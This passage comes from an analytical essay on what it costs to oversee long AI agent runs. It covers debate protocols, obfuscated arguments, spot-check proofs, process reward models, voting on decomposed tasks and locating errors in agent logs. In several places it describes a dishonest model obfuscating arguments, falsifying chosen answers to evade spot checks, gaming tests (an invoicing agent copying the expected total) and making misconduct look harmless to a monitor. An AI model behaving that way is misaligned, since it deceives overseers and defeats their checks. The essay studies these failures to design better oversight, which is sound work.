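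K depends on how the conclusion uses the judgements. If the conclusion repeats the answer to one question, K is about 1. If it follows the majority of a great many judgements, and 90% of people would say yes to each, K is about 2.5 however many judgements there are, because the majority changes only when that share falls to 50%. If the work fails whenever any one of T steps fails, K is about T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol saves judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

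In the paper's formulas, the verifier sets d = 150K, rounded up, and polls the disputed question 192·d²·log 100 times. For K = 1, d is 150 and the poll needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers. The poll has to be this large because the verifier rejects a stated probability that is off by 1/(4d), which here is 1/600, or about the difference between 75.0% and 75.2%. For a chain of 50 steps that must all succeed, K is about 50 and the poll needs 2,500 times as many answers, or roughly 50 billion.

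Even then, the protocol only guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result would raise that guarantee to 99%.

The proof's constants were not chosen to be small, so these numbers are not an estimate of how many judgements debate would need in practice. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, would give the verifier the same accuracy with a sixth of the answers, about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem with different constants in Lean 4, a programming language for computer-verified proofs, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust that version's constants. Still, a 1.7-million-token agent record needs only about 850 window subcalls, so with anywhere near these constants, having people answer every question would take far fewer judgements than debate.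 The theorem is useful for showing how the number of judgements grows. In practice one would presumably put the disputed step to a handful of people and give up the formal guarantee.

### What the rival still has to do

The theorems count human judgements and compute separately. The policy and the rival "ask the oracle" by predicting what a person would say, which takes compute but no human labour. Only the verifier's questions go to people, so the amount of human labour needed during training stays the same as the tasks get longer. When the models are in use, the protocol involves no human feedback, and the overseer trusts the policy's output unless the rival objects.

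The compute needed for checking still grows at least in proportion to the length of the record. In the proof, the honest rival redoes the entire computation to find the bad step, so checking takes roughly as much work as the task. A real rival might only need to read the record, which usually takes less compute than producing it, but it has to read all of it because the error could be anywhere. If the rival reads a long record less accurately than a short one, it may have to split the record into windows too, and then the subcall counts for decomposition trees apply to the rival.

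When answers are random, the honest models use even more compute than the verifier. In the proof, they estimate the probability at every step by sampling, which takes about 50 million samples per step for K = 1 and 1,000 steps. This is partly an artefact of the proof, since a language model can state a probability directly, but it shows how little the theorem was meant to save compute.

The guarantee also depends on the rival's ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both models can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, but say this may overstate the models' abilities. They leave open what happens if human judgement is consistently wrong on some questions. A rival trained from the same base model as the policy could easily miss the same faulty steps, and then neither model would object to them.

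Finally, the policy must write out the full argument. The protocol covers work done in one piece, where the policy produces a solution and the "computation" is the careful check that a person with unlimited patience would make of it. The policy must write down every step of that check. According to a later paper by the same three researchers, a coding agent would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Trajectories don't contain documentation anywhere near this detailed.

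*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper and its extensions, explains why such an argument may be too long to write. A model may have learned a rule of thumb from its training data, and the only justification a person could check might be about as long as the data. Ideally, the model would write a short version in its own terms and expand only the step that the rival disputes. If the short version has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 steps to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps. The models would have to write only the short version and one expansion, or 2,000 steps in total.

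### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Expanding only the disputed step fails because of the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest model can split an easy question into hard ones, so that both models can detect that the argument contains an error but neither can locate it.

The standard example uses prime numbers. Computers can quickly test whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of one that isn't. Suppose a number is the product of two large secret primes, and the dishonest model claims it is prime. The model divides the possible factors into 1,000 intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. The rival has run the test, so it knows the number isn't prime, but to identify a false claim it would have to factor the number. If it guesses, its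 chance of picking one is at most 2 in 1,000. The dishonest model then divides the chosen interval into 1,000 smaller ones, and after three rounds the rival's chance is at most 2 in a billion. To be sure of winning, the rival would have to check every interval, which removes the benefit of expanding only one branch.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) say that obfuscation arose in Barnes's earlier empirical work without anyone designing it, and they think debates are likely to drift towards it in some settings. Training that rewards winning would presumably push debates the same way. In software, for example, the policy could split "this change is safe" into 200 claims about how modules interact, and the rival might know from a failing test that one of them is false but be unable to tell which.

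*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses one possible remedy, which is to let the rival ask test questions it already has the answers to. In the prime example, the rival multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the dishonest model which intervals contain a factor. This can expose a model that only pretends to know. The test questions must look exactly like the real ones, however, and the post gives a counterexample, based on cryptographic hash functions, in which nobody can produce such questions efficiently. The remedy therefore doesn't work in general.

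### Probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, no longer requires the rival to find the flaw. The first model, Alice, splits the question into subclaims. The second, Bob, only gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The next round continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human settles the question. Alice is rewarded when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent between rounds or disagree with the human, provided she correctly predicted the direction of his error. The available reward grows each round, so catching Bob late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

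Suppose Alice makes 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. The one Alice has to pick will almost certainly be true, so his estimate is off by only 0.01 and she earns almost nothing. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to 0.0001. Her obfuscation no longer helps her, because she can't show that his doubts are unreasonable.

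But Bob can also cast doubt on honest arguments by slightly understating the probabilities of many subclaims. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. For a margin ε and a factor ρ below 1, a step of an argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if shifting every subclaim's probability by less than ε shifts the conclusion's probability by less than ρ·ε. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so these shifts must change the conclusion's probability by less than ε/2.

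The question an overseer would most naturally ask fails this test. "Nothing improper happened in any of the 18 window checks" is true only if all 18 answers are right. If Bob lowers the probability of each answer from 100% to 95%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 40%, but stability allows a drop of only 2.5 percentage points. Supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and going with the majority can repair such an argument. At a margin of 0.05, three pieces for each of the 18 claims are not enough, but five are.

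The evidence has to be independent, but repeated subcalls to one model may not be, and the protocol can't check whether they are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average even when her argument is unstable, so an overseer who is wrong about stability mainly risks rejecting good work. This no longer holds if the stability comes from voting on evidence that isn't independent. They call the stability requirement a primary limitation that they are still trying to understand. I would not treat obfuscated arguments as solved on this basis.

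The computation Bob needs in this protocol also includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a million for 10 subclaims and a trillion for 20, and the theorem's formula gives a q of about 512 even in a favourable case (an argument as long as the square of the question's length, the loosest possible margin, and hidden constants equal to 1). The paper proves only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The gap in reward between honest and dishonest play is proportional to 1/n for a question of length n, so training needs on the order of n debates before it gets a useful signal. That is still a lot of debates, but far fewer than in ordinary recursive debate, where the number grows with the length of the full argument.

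### One model and a spot check

Debate needs a rival that is as capable as the policy and has a reason to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and ask what a verifier can do with a single, untrusted model. Their answer depends on whether the computation is what they call ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. (This ε is unrelated to the margin in the stability condition.) The output must stay the same even if an early wrong answer changes which questions are put to the oracle later.

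Their most economical protocol goes as follows:

1. The model carries out the work and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, after which it can't change an entry without the verifier noticing.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, with those answers filled in, produces the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the model reveal them, and puts those questions to the real oracle.

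If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 2/ε spot checks miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. If no more than that fraction are wrong, the result is still right. Using 4.6/ε checks lowers the chance of a miss to 1%. The number of checks depends only on ε, so a computation with a million judgements needs no more checks than an equally robust one with a thousand. The table applies the 2/ε rule to a computation with 5,000 judgements.

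| Wrong answers the result survives | ε | Spot checks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 20 |
| 50 | 1% | 200 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 10,000 |

In the last row, the spot checks take twice as many judgements as asking all 5,000 questions. This agrees with a 2025 impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, no single-model proof system of this kind can work for every computation that consults an oracle. If the oracle's answers are unpredictable and the output depends on all of them, the verifier has to check them all. In a related setting, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) builds on the same construction to rule out proofs that convince the verifier while hiding the solution from it.

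If every answer matters, a person or a machine has to look at all of them, and the protocol only determines which. Debate doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the rival looks at every answer so that the verifier doesn't have to.

Like debate, spot checks reduce the number of judgements people have to make, but the model still has to produce every answer, and the cryptographic proof adds to its work. In practice, an overseer might have a cheap model answer 5,000 questions about a trajectory, combine the answers with ordinary code, and ask people to recheck 200 of the answers.

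Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that needs only one oracle question and no robustness, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The verifier asks about a random point that generally doesn't correspond to any real question, so a person can't answer it, although a database can be extended to do so.

### Which agent runs survive a few wrong answers

There seem to be no measurements of how robust real agent runs are, so one has to reason from the definition. Tasks that add up many similar judgements are the best candidates for robustness. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 support tickets, counts 35% as being about billing, and reports that the share is between 30% and 40%. The report would be false only if the agent had misjudged more than 5% of the tickets, so 40 spot checks would be enough. The caffeine review is similar if it includes hundreds of studies and no single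 one dominates. The definition must hold for every possible input, and any sharp cut-off fails for borderline cases (a count of 30.1%, say), but an overseer could handle those separately.

Most long coding runs look much less robust. If the agent misreads the bug report at step 3, the next 37 steps may all follow from that mistake, so one wrong answer in 40 can change the outcome. Some runs correct themselves, as when a test fails and the agent tries something else. A wrong guess then wastes time but doesn't affect whether the final program works. This robustness depends on the tests, however, and is lost if the policy games them.

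Questions about misconduct are the worst case. A run with one forbidden command among 5,000 harmless ones is a bad run, so a single wrong answer changes the verdict. Two hundred random spot checks would include that command only 4% of the time. The invoicing agent's cheat is a similar case, since it takes up one line of the patch.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against random mistakes, but much less against a model that chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose each of 5,000 questions gets five answers and the verdict depends on every majority being right. A dishonest model can change the verdict by falsifying only three of the 25,000 answers, all on the same question. No two wrong answers can change it, so ε is 2/25,000, and the rule calls for 25,000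 spot checks. That is five times as many judgements as putting each question to a trusted judge once.

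## Experiments on written reasoning: what step-by-step checking costs and catches

The theorems apply to computations already divided into steps. Most experiments on checking in parts use written solutions to mathematics problems, which come close to this because each line should follow from earlier ones. These solutions are short. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), their average length ranged from 3.0 to 10.5 steps across five benchmarks and was 587 tokens on MATH, a set of competition problems. An agent record of 1.7 million tokens is nearly 3,000 times as long.

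### Letting code check what it can

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, built a checker that turns a written solution into something like a program. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the solution, so it can't drop a constraint to make the solution look right.
2. A second call translates the solution into small steps and names the premises of each.
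3. Ordinary code confirms that every premise comes from an earlier step, redoes the calculations, and tests any constraint that can be written as a formula.
4. Further model calls judge the rest: whether a deduction follows from its premises, whether a constraint stated in words still holds, and whether the conclusion follows from what came before.

Calculated from this description, a solution with n steps needs at most about 2n + 3 model calls, or 43 for 20 steps. Zhong and colleagues note that the number of calls grows linearly with the number of steps, which they consider acceptable for moderately long solutions but potentially costly for extremely long ones. Their tests allowed up to five rounds of checking and repair, which could take 215 calls for the same 20 steps, not counting the rewriting.

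The share of these calls that code can replace depends on the subject. Code handled 81% of the checks on calculation steps on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only 3% on CLUTRR, which asks how people in a story are related. The method also helped more where code did more of the checking. With one Qwen model as both solver and checker, it raised the AIME score from 25 to 27 problems out of 30, and the score fell back to 25 when model calls replaced the code. On CLUTRR the method scored 70.0%, about the same as a simpler technique in which the model writes its own checking questions. Most of an overseer's questions about an agent's conduct are more like CLUTRR's than like arithmetic.

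In a separate test on grade-school problems, the checker accepted 9.7% of the solutions that contained an error and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. Suppose a policy solves 900 out of 1,000 such problems correctly. The checker would catch 90 of the 100 incorrect solutions but also reject 103 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. These solutions are short, and false alarms become more common as the number of steps grows.

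One call in this method, the translator, has to read the whole solution at once, and every later check relies on the steps and premises it writes down. With a long trajectory, the translator would have to read all the text that the overseer was trying not to read in one go.

### What a trained verifier costs

An overseer can use a process reward model instead of calling a general-purpose model for every step. A process reward model is a language model trained to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is correct, and it can score every step in a single pass over the text.

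Fadeeva and colleagues used a process reward model with 7 billion parameters to check solutions from a model with 1.5 billion. They estimate that writing five solutions to a MATH problem took 9.1 trillion arithmetic operations, and that writing and checking them took 52.0 trillion. Checking therefore used 4.7 times as much compute as writing, which is simply the ratio of the two models' sizes. A verifier the same size as the policy would use about as much compute as the policy did, and a smaller one less. (These figures cover no training updates, so 4.7 is not yet the cost ratio r.)

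Scoring steps with a process reward model takes little compute per token, but the model reads the reasoning only once. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that the scores became less reliable as the reasoning got deeper.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies in theory how well a verifier of this kind can learn. The verifier judges whether each step in a chain is valid, given the problem and the steps before it. The paper treats the two kinds of mistake differently, because rejecting a good step often only means another attempt, whereas accepting a bad one lets the model build on it. A verifier that must never accept a bad step has to reject any step that might be bad, and the paper gives examples in which allowing it to accept one more bad step avoids an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections.

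Their results are also evidence against training a verifier only once. When a verifier steers the model that writes the solutions, it changes what the model writes, and mistakes that were practically absent from the training data can appear. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where, with the same amount of data, a verifier trained only on recorded interactions accepts bad steps far more often than one trained on the text that its own decisions lead to. An overseer used during reinforcement learning would face the same problem, since the policy keeps changing. Somebody would have to keep labelling new trajectories to train it on, and none of the costs per call include that work.

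### Verifying more or solving more

Someone who only wants correct answers could skip the checking, spend the compute on more attempts, and take the most common answer. Fadeeva and colleagues' results allow a comparison of the two approaches. In the rows with a verifier, the verifier's scores weight the votes or guide the search.

| Method | Trillion operations per MATH problem | Accuracy on MATH | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
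|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 2.1 | 70.6% | 47.9% |
| 25 solutions, plain vote | 44.6 | 76.5% | 56.2% |
| 5 solutions, weighted vote | 52.0 | 78.0% | 54.5% |
| 25 solutions, weighted vote | 253.1 | 80.5% | 59.4% |
| Beam search on step scores | 338.9 | 77.4% | 46.0% |

At around 50 trillion operations, five checked solutions scored 1.5 points higher on MATH than 25 unchecked ones. But the verifier was trained on data based on MATH training problems. On each of the other four benchmarks, 25 unchecked solutions did at least as well as five checked ones, and on logic puzzles they scored 4.6 points higher.

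*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studies how to split a growing compute budget between generating solutions and checking them with verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. It finds that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verifications per solution. If that is a ratio of exponents, as is usual for scaling laws, doubling the verifications per solution means generating about 2.8 to 4 times as many solutions. The share of compute spent on checking still rises, because each solution is verified more times. If one verification takes as much compute as one solution, going from one verification per solution to four raises that share from 50% to 80%.

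An overseer can't make the same trade, though, because more attempts may show which answer is probably right but not whether the policy obtained it honestly on a particular run. If most attempts at the invoicing bug copy the expected total from the test file, a majority vote will favour the copied answer.

Beam search, shown in the bottom row of the table, builds solutions one step at a time and keeps the partial solutions that score highest. It used about 160 times as much compute as a single unchecked solution and was less accurate on average. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* similarly found that searching with step scores did no better than writing several complete solutions and picking the best-scoring one, and used more compute. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) attributes such failures to the verifier, which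 guides the search poorly as problems get more complex or less familiar. A search that selects hard for high scores will choose good steps but also bad ones that the verifier scored too highly. Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores, so I expect it to have the same problem.

One difficulty is that a step can be correct but useless. A step that only restates the problem contains no error, so a step-by-step verifier may give it a high score even though it brings the solution no closer. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore added a second model that predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer. They also accepted steps at random, with a probability that depended on both scores, instead of always keeping the best. This raised average accuracy to 63.1% and used somewhat less compute than beam search.

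### Choosing which steps to check

If verifier calls use most of the compute, the overseer should avoid wasting them. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) tests a way to do this on 500 MATH problems. A small Llama model proposes several possible next steps, and code removes any that break an explicit rule, such as those that use an undefined symbol. A learned score that takes little compute then ranks the rest. The verifier checks only the top few, and the number it checks depends on how much the scores vary.

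| What decides which steps the verifier checks | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it checks all of them | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Code removes invalid steps | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Code, then a ranking with a fixed number of checks | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Code, a fuller ranking and a variable number of checks | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Beam search with 64 calls reached 51.8%. Qu claims a 44% saving in the abstract, but 44.8 calls is only 30% fewer than 64. The rule for varying the number of checks is also puzzling, because it assigns more checks where scores are spread out, while Qu argues that extra checks are most valuable where several candidates are close together.

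Here the verifier helps to choose the next step while the model is still solving the problem. An overseer with a finished trajectory has no rival candidates to rank, so the saving won't carry over directly. Running code before calling a model probably does carry over, since it can only save calls. Using a quick score to decide what to check is riskier. In Qu's setting, a step that the quick score overrates still has to pass the verifier before the model uses it. If an overseer skipped the windows scored as harmless, no later check would catch the score's errors, and training would then reward the policy for making misconduct look harmless to that score.

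### Finding the first error by binary search

An overseer that already knows a solution is wrong can find the error without checking every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that does this to produce training data for process reward models. To test a partial solution, a model finishes it several times, and code compares each final answer with the known one. If two out of three attempts succeed, the partial solution gets a score of 2/3. If none succeed, the partial solution presumably contains a fatal error.

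Suppose an eight-step solution is wrong. The model first continues from step 4, and some of its attempts succeed, so the error must come later. Some attempts from step 6 also succeed, but none from step 7 do, so three tests are enough to identify step 7 as the first error.

With k continuations per test, checking every step of an n-step solution takes up to n·k continuations. Binary search takes about k·log₂ n. For k = 10, the counts are:

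| Steps | Every step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 200 |

However, in each continuation the model tries to finish the whole task. Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps and 50,000 tokens, and the average continuation is half that length. The model then writes 2.5 million tokens for binary search, 50 times the length of the solution, and 5,000 times the length if every step is tested. With a decomposition tree in which the model reads each window once, it processes only about 2.5 times the length, and most of that is reading rather than writing. For an agent run, the overseer would also have to restore the files and programs to their state at the chosen step before letting the agent continue.

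The search also assumes that errors persist, so that the model can recover from any partial solution before the fatal step but from none after it. This assumption was more reasonable for the models of 2024 than for current ones, which often go back and correct mistakes. If the model recovers from a bad step in even one continuation out of ten, the partial solution passes and the search moves on to later steps. The search then finds the point from which the model can no longer recover, which may come long after the first mistake.

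Difficult problems cause the opposite mistake. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct partial solution, there is a 60% chance that all ten continuations will fail, and the search will then mark a correct step as wrong. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) criticises using a fixed number of continuations as inefficient and proposes adapting the number instead.

Above all, the method measures success, so it can't detect cheating that succeeds. In the invoicing run, continuations that start after the agent adds its table of "legacy prices" would pass the tests more often than those that start before, so the method would score the cheat as progress.

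Labels made this way can be extremely expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) says that a related method, which combines tree search with such continuations, can take up to 20 million tokens and hundreds of dollars per training example. It recommends training a model to predict the result instead. A process reward model is such a predictor. Developers run the continuations only once, to train it, and each later check needs only a pass over the text.

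### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues carried out the largest experiment on splitting a task into very small parts. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that wrote out all the moves themselves had reliably managed only five or six disks, which is at most 63 moves.

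Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call for each move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't produce long reasoning. The prompt contained the rules, the complete strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt.

For each move, they collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is correct with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability

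1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

About 1 in 1,000 short answers was wrong. At that rate, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, gives 99.9%. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four.

For s steps and a target probability t of getting everything right, the required lead is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up,

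and the expected cost is approximately

c·s·k / (v·(2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one answer and v is the share of answers that pass a quality filter. The total therefore grows with s·log s, as it does for voting in a decomposition tree.

The filter discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, usually because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. An overseer could easily do the same filtering, since rerunning a subcall that answers one small question takes little compute.

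The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. Nearly all moves needed only the minimum three votes, but step 10,241 took 18. The wrong answers printed in the paper for that step all mistake the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. More generally, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, though the filter made this less frequent. Errors were therefore not fully independent, even on a uniform puzzle with nobody trying to mislead the model.

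Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4.1 mini saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. They projected that an open model, gpt-oss-20B, would cost even less, but found its provider less reliable. Three votes on every move make about 3.1 million answers. The shortest answer in the first round had 256 tokens and the filter's limit was 750, so the total was between 0.8 and 2.4 billion output tokens. At an assumed price of $1.60 per million, the output would cost roughly $1,300 to $3,800, or 0.1 to 0.4 cents per move, not counting the prompts.

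This is cheap for a million correct steps but expensive for a solution of this length. If each move takes ten tokens to write down, the full solution is about 10 million tokens long. Producing it took roughly 80 to 230 times as many output tokens, mainly because each small step had its own reasoning and votes.

### Why the puzzle says little about open-ended reasoning

The Towers of Hanoi is ideal for this method because the model only needs to know the current position of the 20 disks and the previous move, however many moves came before. An agent fixing a bug has no such compact summary of its situation, since any file it has read or command it has run may matter later.

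Nobody had to work out how to divide the task, because the prompt contained a rule that determines every move: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having an insight from carrying out a plan, and say their experiment tests only the latter.

In a smaller experiment, the models themselves voted on how to split each problem and how to combine the results. They solved all the multiplications of five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits. This is progress, but multiplication also has a standard decomposition, which surely appeared many times in the models' training data.

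The cost formula only partly applies to an overseer. Meyerson and colleagues found that larger subtasks make voting exponentially more expensive, because two long answers rarely agree on every move. If each move is right 99% of the time, giving each call 100 moves instead of one about doubles the total cost, and giving it 1,000 multiplies the cost by about 17,000. An overseer's subcalls can avoid this problem by voting on a yes-or-no verdict, since two of them can agree on that however long the window is. The problem returns when subcalls have to report facts to the level above, because two lists of facts will seldom match exactly.

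### Long reasoning and whole proofs

Tests on the long reasoning of recent models are much closer to what an overseer would face. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, which tests how well general-purpose models and process reward models criticise reasoning written by models similar to OpenAI's o1. People annotated the reasoning, and the cost of their work makes the test hard to enlarge. Checking in parts also requires such annotation, which token counts leave out, because somebody has to establish how often an overseer is wrong on trajectories of the relevant length before anyone relies on its verdicts. Careful annotation gets more expensive as trajectories get longer.

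*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a way to reduce human labelling. The project trained one model, the verifier, to find problems in mathematical proofs, and used a second check, called meta-verification, to confirm that the reported problems were real. Another model learned to write proofs and correct its own mistakes before submitting each proof. As the proofs became harder to check, the project used more verification compute to label them automatically, and used those labels to improve the verifier.

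With this arrangement, intensive checking is needed mainly to produce training data, and the improved verifier can later check similar proofs with less effort. This seems to me the most promising way to reduce the work each check takes. Balcan and colleagues describe learned verifiers as integral to recent breakthroughs, including gold-medal-level results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But if repeated checks by similar models all miss the same kind of flaw, the next verifier will learn from their labels to miss it too.

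### When a step depends on something far away

Multiplying the cost per step by the number of steps gives only a rough estimate of what it would cost to check an agent run. MATH solutions have about 70 tokens per step. At that density, a record of 1.7 million tokens would contain about 24,000 steps, and the method of Zhong and colleagues would need up to about 49,000 model calls to check it, which might be affordable with a cheap model.

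The estimate holds only if every step comes with a short, correct list of the earlier facts it depends on. In the Towers of Hanoi, the position of the disks serves as that list. An agent run has no such list, and searching the earlier text for each step's premises makes the computation grow quadratically again, as it does with prefix reading.

Experimenters could measure this directly by planting a fact early in long trajectories and a step that misuses it later, then varying the distance between the two while keeping the total length the same. They would count the calls needed to catch, say, 90% of the planted errors at each distance. They would already know where the errors were, so they wouldn't need annotators to find them.

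## Experiments on agent runs: checking in parts against a single reading

The log of an agent run is messier than a written solution because it mixes reasoning with web pages, error messages and searches that found nothing useful. A step that looks sensible can also ruin the rest of the run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared reading such a log all at once with checking it piece by piece.

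### Finding the step that went wrong

The logs come from multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles take turns. Every run failed on a question from GAIA or AssistantBench, two sets of realistic questions that require tools and web searches. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have 5 to 130 steps.

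Three experts marked the "decisive error" in each log, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. They read the logs and, where necessary, visited the websites the agents had used. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. They left out most of the GAIA questions for Magentic-One because the logs were so long.

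Three methods then used GPT-4o to try to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the formulas below, n is the number of steps in the log, t is the average number of tokens per step, and q is the length of the question and instructions. The formulas leave out the judge's answers, which are short.

- **Whole log at once.** This is a single reading, and costs q + n·t tokens.
- **Step by step.** The judge sees the log up to the current step and decides whether that step contains an error. It stops at the first error it finds. If it stops at step e, the cost is e·q + t·e(e + 1)/2.
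- **Binary search.** The judge reads the log, decides which half contains the error, reads that half, and continues until one step remains. The cost is q·log₂ n + n·t·(1 + ½ + ¼ + …), with the logarithm rounded up and one term in the brackets for each round.

Suppose the log is as long as the invoicing run, with 40 steps of 900 tokens, and the question and instructions take 500 tokens. The formulas give:

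| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Multiple of the log's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 1 | 36,500 | 1.0 |
| Binary search | 6 | 73,875 | 2.1 |
| Step by step, stopping at step 33 | 33 | 521,400 | 14.5 |
| Step by step to the end | 40 | 758,000 | 21.1 |

Apart from the instructions, the last row is the same 738,000 tokens that the policy processed when it produced the run. They match because the step-by-step judge uses prefix reading, as does any agent that receives the whole conversation at every call. If the judge is the same model as the policy, checking a run this way takes about as much reading as producing it did.

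On the 58 Magentic-One logs, GPT-4o used 17,106 tokens per log for a single reading, 34,659 for binary search and 87,720 for the step-by-step method. Binary search used about twice as many tokens as a single reading, as the formula predicts. The step-by-step method used about five times as many, which is fewer than the formula predicts, probably because the judge often stopped long before the end of the log.

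The table shows how often each method was right when GPT-4o wasn't given the correct answer to the original question. An overseer usually wouldn't have that answer either.

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, Magentic-One logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
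| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |

A single reading was clearly best at naming the agent, which requires an overall sense of what happened. The step-by-step method was best at finding the exact step in the Magentic-One logs, but its advantage was only about three of the 58 logs (8.8%, or about five logs, against 3.5%, or about two).

On the short logs, random guessing found the right step more often than any of the three methods. Zhang and colleagues write that every method beat guessing at naming the agent, but in their table the step-by-step method did worse than guessing on the short logs (26.0% against 29.1%). Telling GPT-4o the correct answer to the question raised the step-by-step method's accuracy at finding the step on these logs from 15.3% to 25.5%.

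The comparison also depends on how precisely the overseer needs to locate the error. If a guess within five steps of the error counts as correct, the single reading succeeded on 43% of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 34% for the step-by-step method. A single reading gives a fair idea of where to look, at a fifth of the cost of the step-by-step method.

Zhang and colleagues tried to combine both advantages by using a single reading to identify the agent at fault, then checking only that agent's actions step by step. This found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One logs, or about seven of them. It used 149,177 tokens per log, nearly nine times as many as a single reading and more than the total for running the two methods separately. It probably used so many because errors by the other agents no longer stopped the search, so the judge read further.

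### Why these methods did so badly

None of the three methods is a decomposition tree. The step-by-step judge always sees all the earlier text, and binary search begins by reading the entire log. The study therefore can't show how well an overseer would do if each of its subcalls read one window and passed facts up the tree.

A single wrong judgment can also make either method miss the error. The step-by-step judge stops at the first step it flags, so one false alarm ends the search. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless steps, it would have only a 19% chance of reaching an error at step 33. Binary search can't recover after choosing the wrong half. If each choice were right 90% of the time, six choices in a row would all be right only 53% of the time.

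Binary search was also at a disadvantage because its instructions allowed GPT-4o to answer only "upper half" or "lower half". The instructions for the other two methods asked for reasons, and removing that request lowered the accuracy of both. Binary search might well have done better if GPT-4o had been allowed to give reasons.

Besides GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, Zhang and colleagues tried two reasoning models available at the time on the Magentic-One logs. OpenAI's o1 found the right step in 13.8% of the logs when it went step by step and in 10.3% when it did a single reading. DeepSeek R1 found it in 6.9% and 3.5%, respectively. Going step by step helped both models, but neither became reliable. Models of 2026 would surely do much better, though it is hard to guess which method would gain more.

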